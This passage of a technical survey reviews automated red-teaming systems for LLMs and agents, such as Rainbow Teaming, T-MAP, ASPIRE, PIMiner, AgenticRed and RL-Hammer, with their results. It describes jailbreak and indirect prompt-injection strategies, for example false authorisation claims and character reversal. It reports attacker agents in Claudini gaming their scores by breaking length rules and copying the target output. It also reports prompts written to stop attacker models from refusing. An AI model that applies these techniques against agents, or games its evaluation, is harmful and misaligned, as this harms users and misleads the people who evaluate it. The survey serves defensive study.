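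The measured success rate also depends heavily on the classifier. In a separate test on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, Rainbow Teaming found jailbreaks for 41 requests according to Llama Guard but only 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, with the same attacker model and twice as many prompts, found jailbreaks for 11 and 1, respectively. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but it's hard to say how many of its jailbreaks a strict human judge would accept.

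Reusing prompts across cells helps, since the full method did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only mutated prompts within their own cells. In a search for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B would get wrong, the program stored failed questions in empty cells with a score of 0.1. That archive filled 97% of its cells, compared with 90% when the attacker wrote each question from scratch.

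Prompts also transferred between models, but mostly from safer models to less safe ones. With four tries per prompt, prompts from an archive built against Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral, while those from an archive built against Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the archives for adversarial training. They built 15 archives against Llama 2 7B, paired the prompts from 12 of them with safe refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. On the 300 prompts from the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. But when the team ran Rainbow Teaming from scratch against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new archive's prompts worked. The 39% is a better guide to what an attacker who keeps searching would achieve, because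 the 0.3% measures resistance to prompts like those the model was trained on.

### What the successors changed

The models in those experiments are long obsolete, but many later methods use the same kind of search, including the evolutionary attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three direct successors each changed a different part of the loop.

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds a short history to each cell. The history holds the last three prompts to occupy the cell, each with a written criticism of how well it worked, and the attacker reads these before writing the next prompt. Against Llama 2 7B, 74% of the final prompts worked, compared with 54% for the paper's own version of Rainbow Teaming. More than half of the gain came from two of the eleven risk categories, privacy and specialised advice. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 65% with a history of three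 entries and 49% with four.

Pala, Toh and colleagues (2024), in *Ferret*, had the attacker write several mutations per iteration and used a scoring model to choose the best. The best scorer was a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. They reported a 95% success rate, which they describe as 46% higher than Rainbow Teaming's. Ranking by score brings back the risk that Samvelyan and colleagues found with Llama Guard, that the attacker learns to exploit the scorer.

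Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, let each cell hold any number of prompts. A classifier estimates the probability $f(x')$ that the response to a new prompt $x'$ is unsafe, and the program adds the prompt to its cell $G[z]$ if this exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which they set at 0.6:

$$G[z] \leftarrow G[z] \cup \{x' \mid f(x') > \eta\}$$

The archive never replaces a prompt, so good prompts accumulate. The rule also keeps out weak prompts even when a cell is empty, so the sonnet prompt that scored 0.1 in the example above would never have entered the archive, and neither would its descendants.

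Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 unique prompts, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. A variant of RainbowPlus that reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell reached a success rate of 95.6% on one set of starting prompts, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 54.4%. Dang and colleagues measured diversity only on this variant, because the calculation was too slow for the full collection, and found it was about the same as Rainbow Teaming's. It is therefore unclear how many of the 10,418 prompts are distinct attacks. One size of Llama Guard 3 guided the search and another graded the results, so the two classifiers may make the same mistakes.

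The baselines in these comparisons are weak too. Rainbow Teaming reached 92% on Llama 2 7B in its original tests but only 54% in Toh and colleagues' reproduction. They attribute the drop mainly to using an attacker with 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Dang and colleagues used an even smaller attacker, with 3 billion parameters, and their reproduction reached only 2.8% in one test. The new methods do seem to work better with small attacker models, but it is less clear whether they would beat Rainbow Teaming if it used the attacker it was designed for.

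### T-MAP: prompts that make an agent act

*T-MAP* (March 2026) adapts the archive to agents. The attacker is the user, and the aim is to find a prompt that makes the agent complete a whole chain of tool calls. Getting the agent to agree to a harmful request is not enough, because it might then call the wrong tool or stop halfway, whereas a chatbot has done the harm once it writes the forbidden text.

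As a harmless example, suppose a developer has forbidden an agent to organise surprise parties. A successful attack has to make it find a colleague's birthday in a chat channel and then email an invitation. T-MAP grades each run at one of four levels:

- Level 0: the agent refuses.
- Level 1: it tries, but the tool calls produce errors, perhaps because it looks for a channel that doesn't exist.
- Level 2: it completes part of the task, such as finding the birthday.
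- Level 3: it sends the invitation.

The archive is a grid of eight risk categories by eight attack styles, for 64 cells. Each iteration picks a parent prompt from the cells with successful prompts and a destination cell from anywhere in the grid. An analyst model then extracts reasons for success from the record of the parent's run and reasons for failure from the record of the destination cell's current prompt. The attacker uses both lists to write a new prompt.

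The attacker also gets a record of how tools have worked together so far, which the paper calls a tool call graph. Each arrow in the graph represents one tool call following another and stores how often that step succeeded, how often it failed, and the reasons for each. If searching the chat channel and then opening the calendar has failed five times, the attacker can write a prompt that leads the agent through a different sequence of tools. Every run updates the graph, so the attacker can learn even from a prompt that doesn't win its cell. Building the graph requires at least grey-box access.

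The new prompt replaces the current one in the cell if it reaches a higher level. If they tie, the judge compares the two runs and keeps the prompt that got closer to causing the harm.

The main target was an agent running on GPT-5-mini, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as attacker, analyst and judge. Each method generated 300 prompts in each of five environments, which gave the agent access to Slack, Gmail, a web browser, a file system and code execution. The table shows averages over the five environments. The first two columns describe the 64 prompts in the final archive, and the last column counts the different sequences of tool calls that led to a level 3 result.

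| Method | Refused (level 0) | Fully carried out (level 3) | Different successful sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

The Rainbow-style search got past most refusals, but many of its prompts stalled at level 2. T-MAP turned more of them into completed actions. Removing the tool call graph lowered the level 3 rate from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in errors. Removing the analyst lowered it to 49.8% and increased refusals. (The complete system's figures differ slightly here from those in the table.)

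Results varied by environment, from 37.5% with the browser to 84.4% with the file system. Among the nine target models tested with the code-running tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were much easier to attack. When the agent had tools from several environments at once, 46% of the distinct tool sequences that T-MAP found combined tools from more than one environment, compared with 14–23% for the other methods.

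A judge model assigned these levels, whereas AgentDojo uses a checker. The judge's grades correlated well with those of human annotators on 96 runs (0.83), but it could still have misgraded individual runs. The experiments ran in sandboxes without the permission checks and confirmation requests that real products often have, so success rates in deployment could be lower.

### ASPIRE: counting vulnerabilities instead of successes

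*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies the search for variety to indirect prompt injection. The system, which is for developers testing their own agents, chooses a consequence, an injection method and an environment in which to plant the text, then writes the planted text and an innocent user request. In the lunch appointment scenario, the consequence is a new calendar entry, the method might be to phrase the request as a follow-up from a meeting, and the environment is the inbox.

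Each combination of consequence, method and environment acts as a cell. It counts as one unique vulnerability once a test succeeds, and further successes with the same combination don't add to the count.

ASPIRE uses a graph instead of a fixed grid. It starts by studying the agent's tools and mapping the routes that planted text might take, for example from the inbox, through the email-reading tool and the agent's planning, to the calendar tool. After each test, it updates the graph to show which links worked, which were blocked and which remain untested. Two models use the graph to propose tests. The Explore model looks for consequences that no test has yet achieved, while the Exploit model repairs near misses and varies attacks that worked. Each model proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds.

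He, Mitra and colleagues ran each model alone and then both together, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target:

| Version | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who compared the first two versions by success rate would choose the one that finds less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the Exploit-only version could use only the candidates from the initial study of the tools. But success rate and the number of vulnerabilities also rank defences differently. PI-Guard, a model that detects injections, lowered the success rate more than the defence MELON did in both benchmarks tested. It still left 84 unique vulnerabilities, compared with 78 for MELON.

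The comparison with older attackers is less convincing. Two of them, VeriGrey and AgentXploit, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, although VeriGrey reached 68% against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were limited to the benchmarks' fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE wrote its own. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to review a schedule and handle any follow-ups, which is close to asking it to act on whatever it reads. The gap therefore reflects both a better search and more favourable user requests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It does show that an agent that resists injections in a benchmark's tasks may be vulnerable during other ordinary tasks. Finding each vulnerability cost between $0.23 and $2.00 on average.

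### What a full archive can hide

Different cells can contain almost the same attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the BLEU filter, the share of working prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap in wording between prompts (self-BLEU) rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search was reusing a few strong prompts across the grid. Judged by success rate alone, the archive would have seemed to improve.

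The filter helps, but it compares a prompt only with its parent, and only by wording. An attacker can pass it by rewording the same trick. Damianakis and Psounis point out this weakness in diversity measures based on surface text. T-MAP's count of different tool sequences is harder to inflate this way. On average, about 37 of its 64 cells held a level 3 attack, but all the prompts it tried produced only about 22 different successful sequences, so some of those cells must contain different prompts for the same series of actions.

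Labels can also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before writing the prompt. Llama Guard checks whether the response violates the intended risk category, but nothing checks the attack style, so a prompt stored under "misspellings" may not contain any.

He, Mitra and colleagues also report how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread over the categories. If a share $p_k$ of them falls into category $k$, and there are $K$ categories, the evenness is

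$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}.$$

It is 1 when every category has the same share and 0 when one category has everything. Ten vulnerabilities split 7, 1, 1 and 1 over four categories would score 0.68. For ASPIRE's consequences, the score was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker but 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose successes were concentrated in fewer types of harm. This is a sign of mode collapse that the success rate wouldn't reveal. (Some attackers trained by reinforcement learning address the same problem by making diversity part of the reward.)

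No measure of this kind can detect a category that nobody thought to include. The poetry archive has no column for spreading a request over several messages, so an attacker could fill all nine cells without testing the gradual escalation that Crescendo uses. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed their features in advance and suggest that future systems might discover features on their own.

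Later work has mostly added features by hand. *RedTWIZ* (2025) fills a ten-by-ten grid with sets of prompts for whole conversations, and *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the attacker write as different people, including expert testers and ordinary users. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks by strategy and by how they encode the request, and finds that different models are weak in different cells.

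ASPIRE goes a little further by allowing new values for one of the three features. Its Explore model reserves one test per round for a consequence that isn't on the list yet, and the new consequence has to be a real change in the world, not a new name for an old one. The 96 vulnerabilities still involved only six injection methods, whereas the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use divides injections into 132 sub-techniques. Finer categories could yield a much higher count from the same attacks, so counts of unique vulnerabilities are comparable only between systems that use the same categories.

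## Attackers that keep notes or redesign themselves

An archive stores attacks that worked, but usually not why they worked. Suppose a limerick prompt succeeds because it asks the chatbot to correct a poem instead of writing one. The archive keeps the prompt but doesn't record that idea, so a search against another chatbot may have to find it again. Several newer attackers write such lessons down in ordinary language and read them before their next attempt. Others go further and rewrite their own programs.

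### Turning attempts into strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a library of jailbreak strategies. It defines a strategy as whatever text raised the judge's score from one attempt to another, so a program can find strategies by comparing attempts.

For example, two prompts might be tried on the chatbot that mustn't write poetry. In response to the first, the chatbot just says that it doesn't write verse, and the judge scores this 2. The second asks it to correct a student's limerick. The chatbot writes an improved version, and the judge scores this 8. A summariser model compares the two prompts and writes a library entry with a strategy name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example. Its input also includes the strategies already in the library, so that it doesn't add the same one twice.

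The program indexes this entry by the target's response to the weaker prompt, stored as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a target later gives a similar response, the program finds the closest stored responses and picks the strategies with the largest score gains. If the best gain is above 5, it tells the attacker to use that strategy. If the gains are between 2 and 5, it suggests combining several. If they are all below 2, it lists the strategies as ones to avoid. The first attempt at each request uses no strategy because there is no response to look up yet.

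On the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 57.7% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. It reached 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo but only 3% on Claude 2. The targets all date from 2023 and 2024. AutoDAN-Turbo had practised on the same 400 requests while building its library, though Liu and colleagues gave the other methods as many iterations. Its success rate fell by less than four percentage points on requests from other datasets.

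Because the library is text, a different attacker can use it. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B and used it against Llama 3 70B. The attack succeeded 41% of the time when Llama 2 7B was the attacker and 59% when Llama 3 70B was, so the choice of attacker matters a good deal even with the same library. Letting Llama 3 70B add its own strategies raised the rate by less than two more percentage points.

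AutoDAN-Turbo mostly learns from its own attempts, although people can add strategies by hand. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes new attacks from the research literature. One agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year, rates them for novelty and reported results, and turns the promising methods into Python code. It also proposes its own combinations of methods. It tries each new attack on a sample of HarmBench and revises the code if fewer than 30% of attempts succeed.

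A second agent does the testing and can start from a broad risk such as hate speech and write its own test prompts. It chooses an attack for each prompt using a record of how often each attack has worked, how much it cost and how often the agent has used it. The record also covers combinations of attacks.

| Target (2023–24) | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 60% | 67% | 82% |
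| GPT-4o | 53% | 66% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 5% | 2% | 28% |

AutoRedTeamer did best on two of the four targets and tied on a third. Its largest relative gain was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One published jailbreak template reached 14% on that model without any search, so access to other people's attacks probably explains a good part of the improvement. AutoRedTeamer also needed only 82 model calls before testing, compared with about 60,000 to build AutoDAN-Turbo's library. Once it had that library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer calls per request than AutoRedTeamer on every target except Claude, where it used 258 and still mostly failed.

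### How PIMiner learns from a run

Wang and colleagues' PIMiner keeps notes on indirect prompt injection. They trained it in eight runs, each pairing 20 scenarios from either AgentDojo or IPI Arena with one of four targets: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each scenario allowed at most ten attempts, for a maximum of 1,600 in total. Claude Opus 4.7 played every role, in separate sessions that communicated only through text files.

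A run works as follows:

1. For each scenario, the router reads a summary of every strategy file and picks up to three. If nothing fits, it can pick a blank template, and the attacker starts from scratch.
2. The attacker reads the chosen files in full. It also sees its earlier attempts on this scenario and a digest of the scenarios already finished in the same run, which has a limit of 20,000 characters. Before each new attempt it has to explain the last failure by referring to what the target did.
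3. After the last scenario, a digester sorts the successes by mechanism. If a known strategy worked in a familiar setting, the digester adds an example to its file. If the strategy worked somewhere new, the digester also widens the file's stated scope. It creates a new file only for a mechanism that no existing file describes.
4. The digester then looks for patterns in the failures. If a strategy failed where its file predicted success, the digester narrows the stated scope. If the failures have a condition in common, it adds this to the file.

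In the calendar scenario, one strategy was to present the lunch appointment as a step required for the summary. If the same idea later works on an agent booking a train, the digester widens the scope of that strategy's file instead of creating a new one. If the strategy keeps failing when the user has asked for a one-line answer, the digester records this as a failure condition. A run with no successes can therefore still improve the library. The digester must cite a specific attack for every change, which keeps speculation out.

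By the end of training, PIMiner had seven strategies in ten files. Two of the strategies supplied about 80% of the stored examples. One presents the attacker's action as a step the agent must complete before it can continue, and the other imitates the formatting of a user message. The second worked mainly on GPT-5-nano, which accounted for 18 of its 29 examples. All eight examples of another strategy, posing as someone the agent already trusts, came from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The digest of recent successes reduces the number of attempts needed, but it probably also encourages the attacker to repeat itself.

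### How much PIMiner's memory helps

Wang and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on new scenarios, 21 from IPI Arena and 30 from AgentDojo. The table shows the share of these scenarios that PIMiner broke within ten attempts.

| Target | In training? | IPI Arena | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
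| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 each represent a single scenario. PIMiner hadn't practised on it, but it hadn't practised on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.1 either, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the result. Opus 4.5 was probably much harder to attack.

PIMiner's first attempt against Sonnet 4.5 worked in 28.6% of the IPI Arena scenarios. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an average of 1.0% for the human participants in the competition behind the benchmark. But PIMiner's first attempt followed training that included that model, and the human average presumably includes a lot of early experimentation.

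PIMiner broke all 30 InjecAgent test scenarios against GPT-5-nano, its most striking result. The reported figures for PAIR and TAP are 1% and 8%, but Wang and colleagues took these from the paper on PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and did not rerun the methods. PIMiner also gets credit if any of ten attempts succeeds, a measure the PAIR and TAP figures don't use. GPT-5-nano was one of the models PIMiner trained against, though the training did not include InjecAgent. PISmith and RL-Hammer, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, reached 100% and 96%, so PIMiner roughly matched them.

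An ablation measures the memory's contribution more fairly. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with an attacker that, like PAIR, remembered only the current scenario, using four targets that PIMiner had not trained against. Together, the library and the digest raised the average success rate on IPI Arena by about 20 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, and by about 18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gains are substantial but much smaller than the gap between 1% and 100%. Each kind of memory also helped on its own.

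The router mainly saves money by shortening the attacker's input, which fell by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet. The success rate fell by about one point with Haiku but rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet, perhaps because irrelevant strategies had distracted the attacker.

Wang and colleagues also gave the library to PAIR, using attacker models from other companies. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini on IPI Arena rose from 14% to 52%, or from three scenarios to eleven. So the notes are useful to models that didn't write them. However, GPT-4o-mini was the easiest of the nine targets on that benchmark, so this experiment doesn't show how much the notes would help against a hard one.

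Training cost about $20 in calls to the target models. This figure excludes the attacking Claude models, which Wang and colleagues assume the user already pays for through a subscription.

### Testing a note before keeping it

PIMiner's digester requires evidence for each edit, but the system doesn't check whether the edited library attacks any better. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this check. Its attacker, GPT-4o mini, has seven jailbreak tools. Six are existing methods, including GCG and FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its characters. The seventh is new and rephrases a failed prompt. The attacker's instructions on which tools to prefer and what to try after a failure are in a single document, the skill. A stronger model revises the skill over four rounds.

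Zhang and colleagues split their test cases into three groups. The system learns from the first, uses the second to decide whether to keep a revision, and uses the third only for the final results. If $J(s)$ is the average score on the second group with skill $s$, then the skill after round $i$ is

$$s_i^* = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_i & \text{if } J(\hat{s}_i) > J(s_{i-1}^*) \\ s_{i-1}^* & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

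where $\hat{s}_i$ is the proposed revision. The system also remembers rejected revisions, so that it doesn't propose them again.

An attacker that learns from successful runs can credit the wrong tool. Suppose it always tries role play first, but the target complies only after FlipAttack. Role play then appears in every successful run, and a careless summary would list it as effective. The attacker would then use it even more, which would reinforce the error. RedEvoAgent therefore credits only the last tool used before the success. It also measures how well each tool works alone before writing the first version of the skill.

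The main targets were open models running in Claude Code or Codex, two commercial harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and files). With MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the skill raised the attacker's success rate on Agent Security Bench from 77.5% to 93.2% and cut the average number of tool calls from 3.0 to 1.8. But FlipAttack alone reached 91.8%, and the original, undisguised requests worked 72.5% of the time. The skill apparently taught the attacker mainly to use its best tool. Without the measurements of individual tools, the system reached only 76.9%, slightly worse than with no skill.

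The benefit was clearer on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. When the target was DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in Claude Code, the average harm score was 34.3 with no skill, 67.9 with FlipAttack alone and 74.3 with the skill.

The check can still accept a bad revision. On AgentHarm with MiniMax, the last revision raised the score on the second group from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the final test score from 28.8 to 20.8. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this revision had replaced advice to try many different tools with advice to repeat two of them. The second group contained only 20 cases, very few for choosing between strategies.

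### Rewriting the attack program

Notes can change what an attacker tries, but they don't change the program that uses them. *AutoRISE* measured how much this limit matters by having three versions of a coding agent each spend 30 rounds improving an attack program against GPT-4.1. The first version could change only numerical settings, such as how often the program used each technique. The second could also add written strategies to a library, and the third could rewrite any of the attack code.

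Over the last 13 rounds, the three agents' average success rates were 46%, 64% and 79%. The second agent added seven strategies, but each one kept the attacks varied for only a round or two. The third wrote functions that merged several techniques into one prompt, and code that chose a technique according to the type of harm. The best rounds of these two agents were much closer, at 83% and 85%, so freedom to edit the code mainly made good results more consistent. The experiment used only one target, which is no longer hard to attack.

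Code helped most in a separate run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where the starting techniques worked only 1–2% of the time. The agent then wrote code for two more techniques, which produced 97% of the successes. One encodes requests in a cipher, and the other puts many harmless examples in front of the request. This run and another against easier targets cost $116 in total.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write complete attack systems that specify which models to call, in what order, and how to use the judge's scores. In each generation, GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier systems with their success rates and writes several new ones. A program tries these on a small set of requests, evaluates the best one more thoroughly and adds it to the archive. After six generations, the best system against Llama 2 7B succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests, compared with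 60% for the best human-designed method.

Systems that evolved against small open models also worked on newer commercial ones, with 100% success on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and just under half on Claude Haiku 4.5. Yuan and colleagues took the results for other methods from another paper. X-Teaming, a human-designed method, reached 95.5%, 75.5% and 47.5% on the same three models, so the automated design has only a small lead there. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 15.5% on GPT-5.1, while PAIR, which has no library, reached 72.5%, so a library evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage on later models.

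The evolved systems can query the target and the judge repeatedly and stop at the first success, so the 100% doesn't mean that any single prompt always works. The judge is also somewhat lenient. Five people reviewed 200 responses, and of those that the majority considered harmless, the judge had counted a quarter as jailbreaks.

Coding agents can improve gradient attacks too. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents 33 existing white-box algorithms, along with their results and a script for testing new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote new algorithms in the style of GCG and practised on a neutral task, making small open models output random strings of tokens.

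The researchers then tried the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. One algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82% even after automatic tuning. So at least some of the weakness that *The Attacker Moves Second* attributes to gradient attacks came from the particular algorithms.

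### How much the agents invent

In both projects, the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two systems in their starting archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. When Panfilov and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only GCG as a starting point, its best algorithm had an average error of 2.12 on the practice task, compared with 0.12 when it started from the full collection. They found that most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again.

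Mode collapse also occurs in attacker designs. In one of the *AgenticRed* searches, all ten generations used fixed attack templates and genetic operators that recombine and alter prompts, and eight included attempts to suppress phrases typical of refusals. Yuan and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 keeps returning to these designs because it learned them from the red-teaming literature.

An agent that can edit code also has more ways to exploit its score. Late in one *Claudini* run, Claude started making the attack string longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its score on the practice example but not on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut, copying the desired output into the starting input. This did very well even on new random strings. The weakness showed only when the researchers used the algorithm on a different task,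 prompt injection, where it did worse than the tuned older methods.

### Recording why an attack worked

If a stored attack fails on a new version of an agent, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the attack may be poorly suited to the new version. A record of what worked doesn't show which happened. AHA, the system in *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), therefore stores explanations that evidence could refute. It has to write down each explanation before it designs the attack, so it can't invent one afterwards to fit the result.

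For the lunch appointment, the hypothesis might be that the agent adds the entry because the message claims to come from a colleague and the agent doesn't verify the sender. AHA also states in advance that the hypothesis would be refuted if the agent does verify the sender. It then runs the attack and examines the record. If the agent verified the sender, found that it was a stranger and added the appointment anyway, the attack succeeded but the hypothesis was wrong.

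An explanation becomes a confirmed concept if it has led to at least one successful attack and passes two further tests. With $n_{\text{conf}}$ confirmations among $n_{\text{obs}}$ conclusive observations, these are

$$n_{\text{conf}} \geq 3 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n_{\text{conf}}+1}{n_{\text{obs}}+2} \geq 0.6.$$

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, which passes, but three of each give 4/8, or 0.5, which fails. AHA keeps the concepts in a graph that links related explanations, whereas the graph in ASPIRE, by He, Mitra and colleagues, links places within one agent.

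Mao and colleagues tested AHA on Claude Code and Codex, each running three Chinese open models, with three sets of scenarios. After the discovery phase, every method got one attempt at each new scenario, with no feedback. AHA's concepts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average. AutoRISE's attack program came second with 32.8%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's library reached about 30%.

There are two reasons to discount this lead. First, replaying the attack texts published with the benchmarks averages 37%, which beats all the other search methods. Those methods normally get several attempts with feedback, so a single attempt is a poor test of them. Second, AHA's researcher ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the other methods used Qwen 3.7 Max to write their discovery attacks. When Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, its success rate on the AgentHazard scenarios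 fell from 86% to 70%, which only tied the best competitor. It kept a clear lead on AgentDyn (34% to 23%) and a negligible one on DTap (53% to 52%).

The tests of AHA's own parts are more convincing. When AHA didn't state in advance what would refute an explanation, average success fell by 13 points. Every ten rounds, a separate critic reviews the concepts for gaps and for signs that AHA is exploiting the judge. In one setting, removing the critic barely changed success during discovery (74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered success on new scenarios by 18 points. So an attacker's success during its own search can be a poor guide to how well its lessons work in new scenarios.

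AHA found 117 concepts, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The largest family, false claims of authorisation, appeared in 15 of the 18 settings. Other families depended more on the situation. Concepts from the DTap scenarios worked 54% of the time on AgentHazard but only 8% on AgentDyn.

An explanation also suggests a repair, so the researchers wrote a patch for each family that occurred on AgentHazard, such as a check for authorisation before any privileged action. Together, the patches lowered the attack success rate there by 41 points, to 33% in Codex and 37% in Claude Code. But this test replayed existing attacks. An attacker that could adapt to the patches might succeed more often, as Nasr and colleagues found with many earlier defences.

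### When the attacker refuses

All of these systems need a model that will write attacks, but the most capable models have had safety training that discourages it. This training probably handicapped GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker, and it caused the empty results that Hofer and colleagues got from GPT-5-mini.

Newer systems try to work around refusals by the attacker model. *AutoRISE* tells the model that writes its prompts that the work is red-teaming research, and automatically discards any output that begins with a refusal. *PIMiner*'s instructions tell the attacker never to give up on a scenario. Other systems divide the work so that the most capable model doesn't have to write harmful text. In *AgenticRed*, GPT-5 designs the system while Mixtral or a small Qwen model writes the prompts. In *Claudini*, the agents write optimisation code and practise on random strings. The researchers had other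 reasons for these choices, such as comparability with earlier work, but they probably also reduce refusals.

An attacker's refusals are inconvenient, and they can also make the target look safer than it is if the evaluation counts them as failed attacks. This error could be largest for the most harmful goals, which a safety-trained attacker is most likely to refuse. Harmless stand-ins such as the lunch appointment should reduce the problem in tests of prompt injection, but they help less with jailbreaks, where the test is usually whether the target will comply with a harmful request.

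## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights after each batch of attempts, so that it becomes more likely to write attacks like the ones that worked. An attacker earns no reward when it refuses to write an attack, so this training should also reduce the refusals that hampered some of PAIR's and TAP's attackers. Because the method requires access to the attacker's weights, academic teams train small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in the work described here.

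### From a reward to new weights

Most recent attackers of this kind use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. Older algorithms need either a second model that predicts future rewards or a collection of attack pairs labelled better and worse. GRPO only needs several attempts at the same scenario, which it compares with one another. In the calendar scenario, one training step works as follows:

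1. The attacker writes a group of messages, say four, for the same user task and the same goal.
2. The program puts each message into a fresh copy of the inbox and runs the target. The checker returns 1 if the lunch appointment appears in the calendar and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better the message did than the rest of its group:

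$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. It adjusts the weights to make messages with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A larger advantage has a larger effect, up to a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose only the first of four messages works, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The successful message gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Every word in the successful message gets the same +1.73, including words that made no difference, so the attacker needs many more groups of messages to learn which words mattered.

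If all four messages fail, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the attacker learns nothing about what works. The same happens if all four succeed, but that matters less because its attacks already work. A GRPO attacker that receives only zeros can fail thousands of times without improving, whereas PAIR can at least use the text of a refusal to guess what caused it. This sparse-reward problem is worst against the robust targets that developers most want to test.

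Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, write down how often a group is useful. If each attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With 15 attempts per group and a success rate of 2%, about 26% of groups teach something. At 0.1%, only 1.5% do.

### Adding an easier target

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, first tried training a prompt-injection attacker with plain GRPO. The attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with no special defence, but almost never against models that developers had trained to resist injections. Training it on Llama first and then on GPT-4o didn't work either, because it had already specialised in tricks that only fooled Llama.

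Partway through training against an easy model, however, some attacks briefly worked on a robust one too. The attacker RL-Hammer therefore trains against an easy target and a robust target at the same time. An attack earns the full reward if it works on both and part of the reward if it works on only one. From early in training, the easy target provides groups of attacks in which some succeed and some fail.

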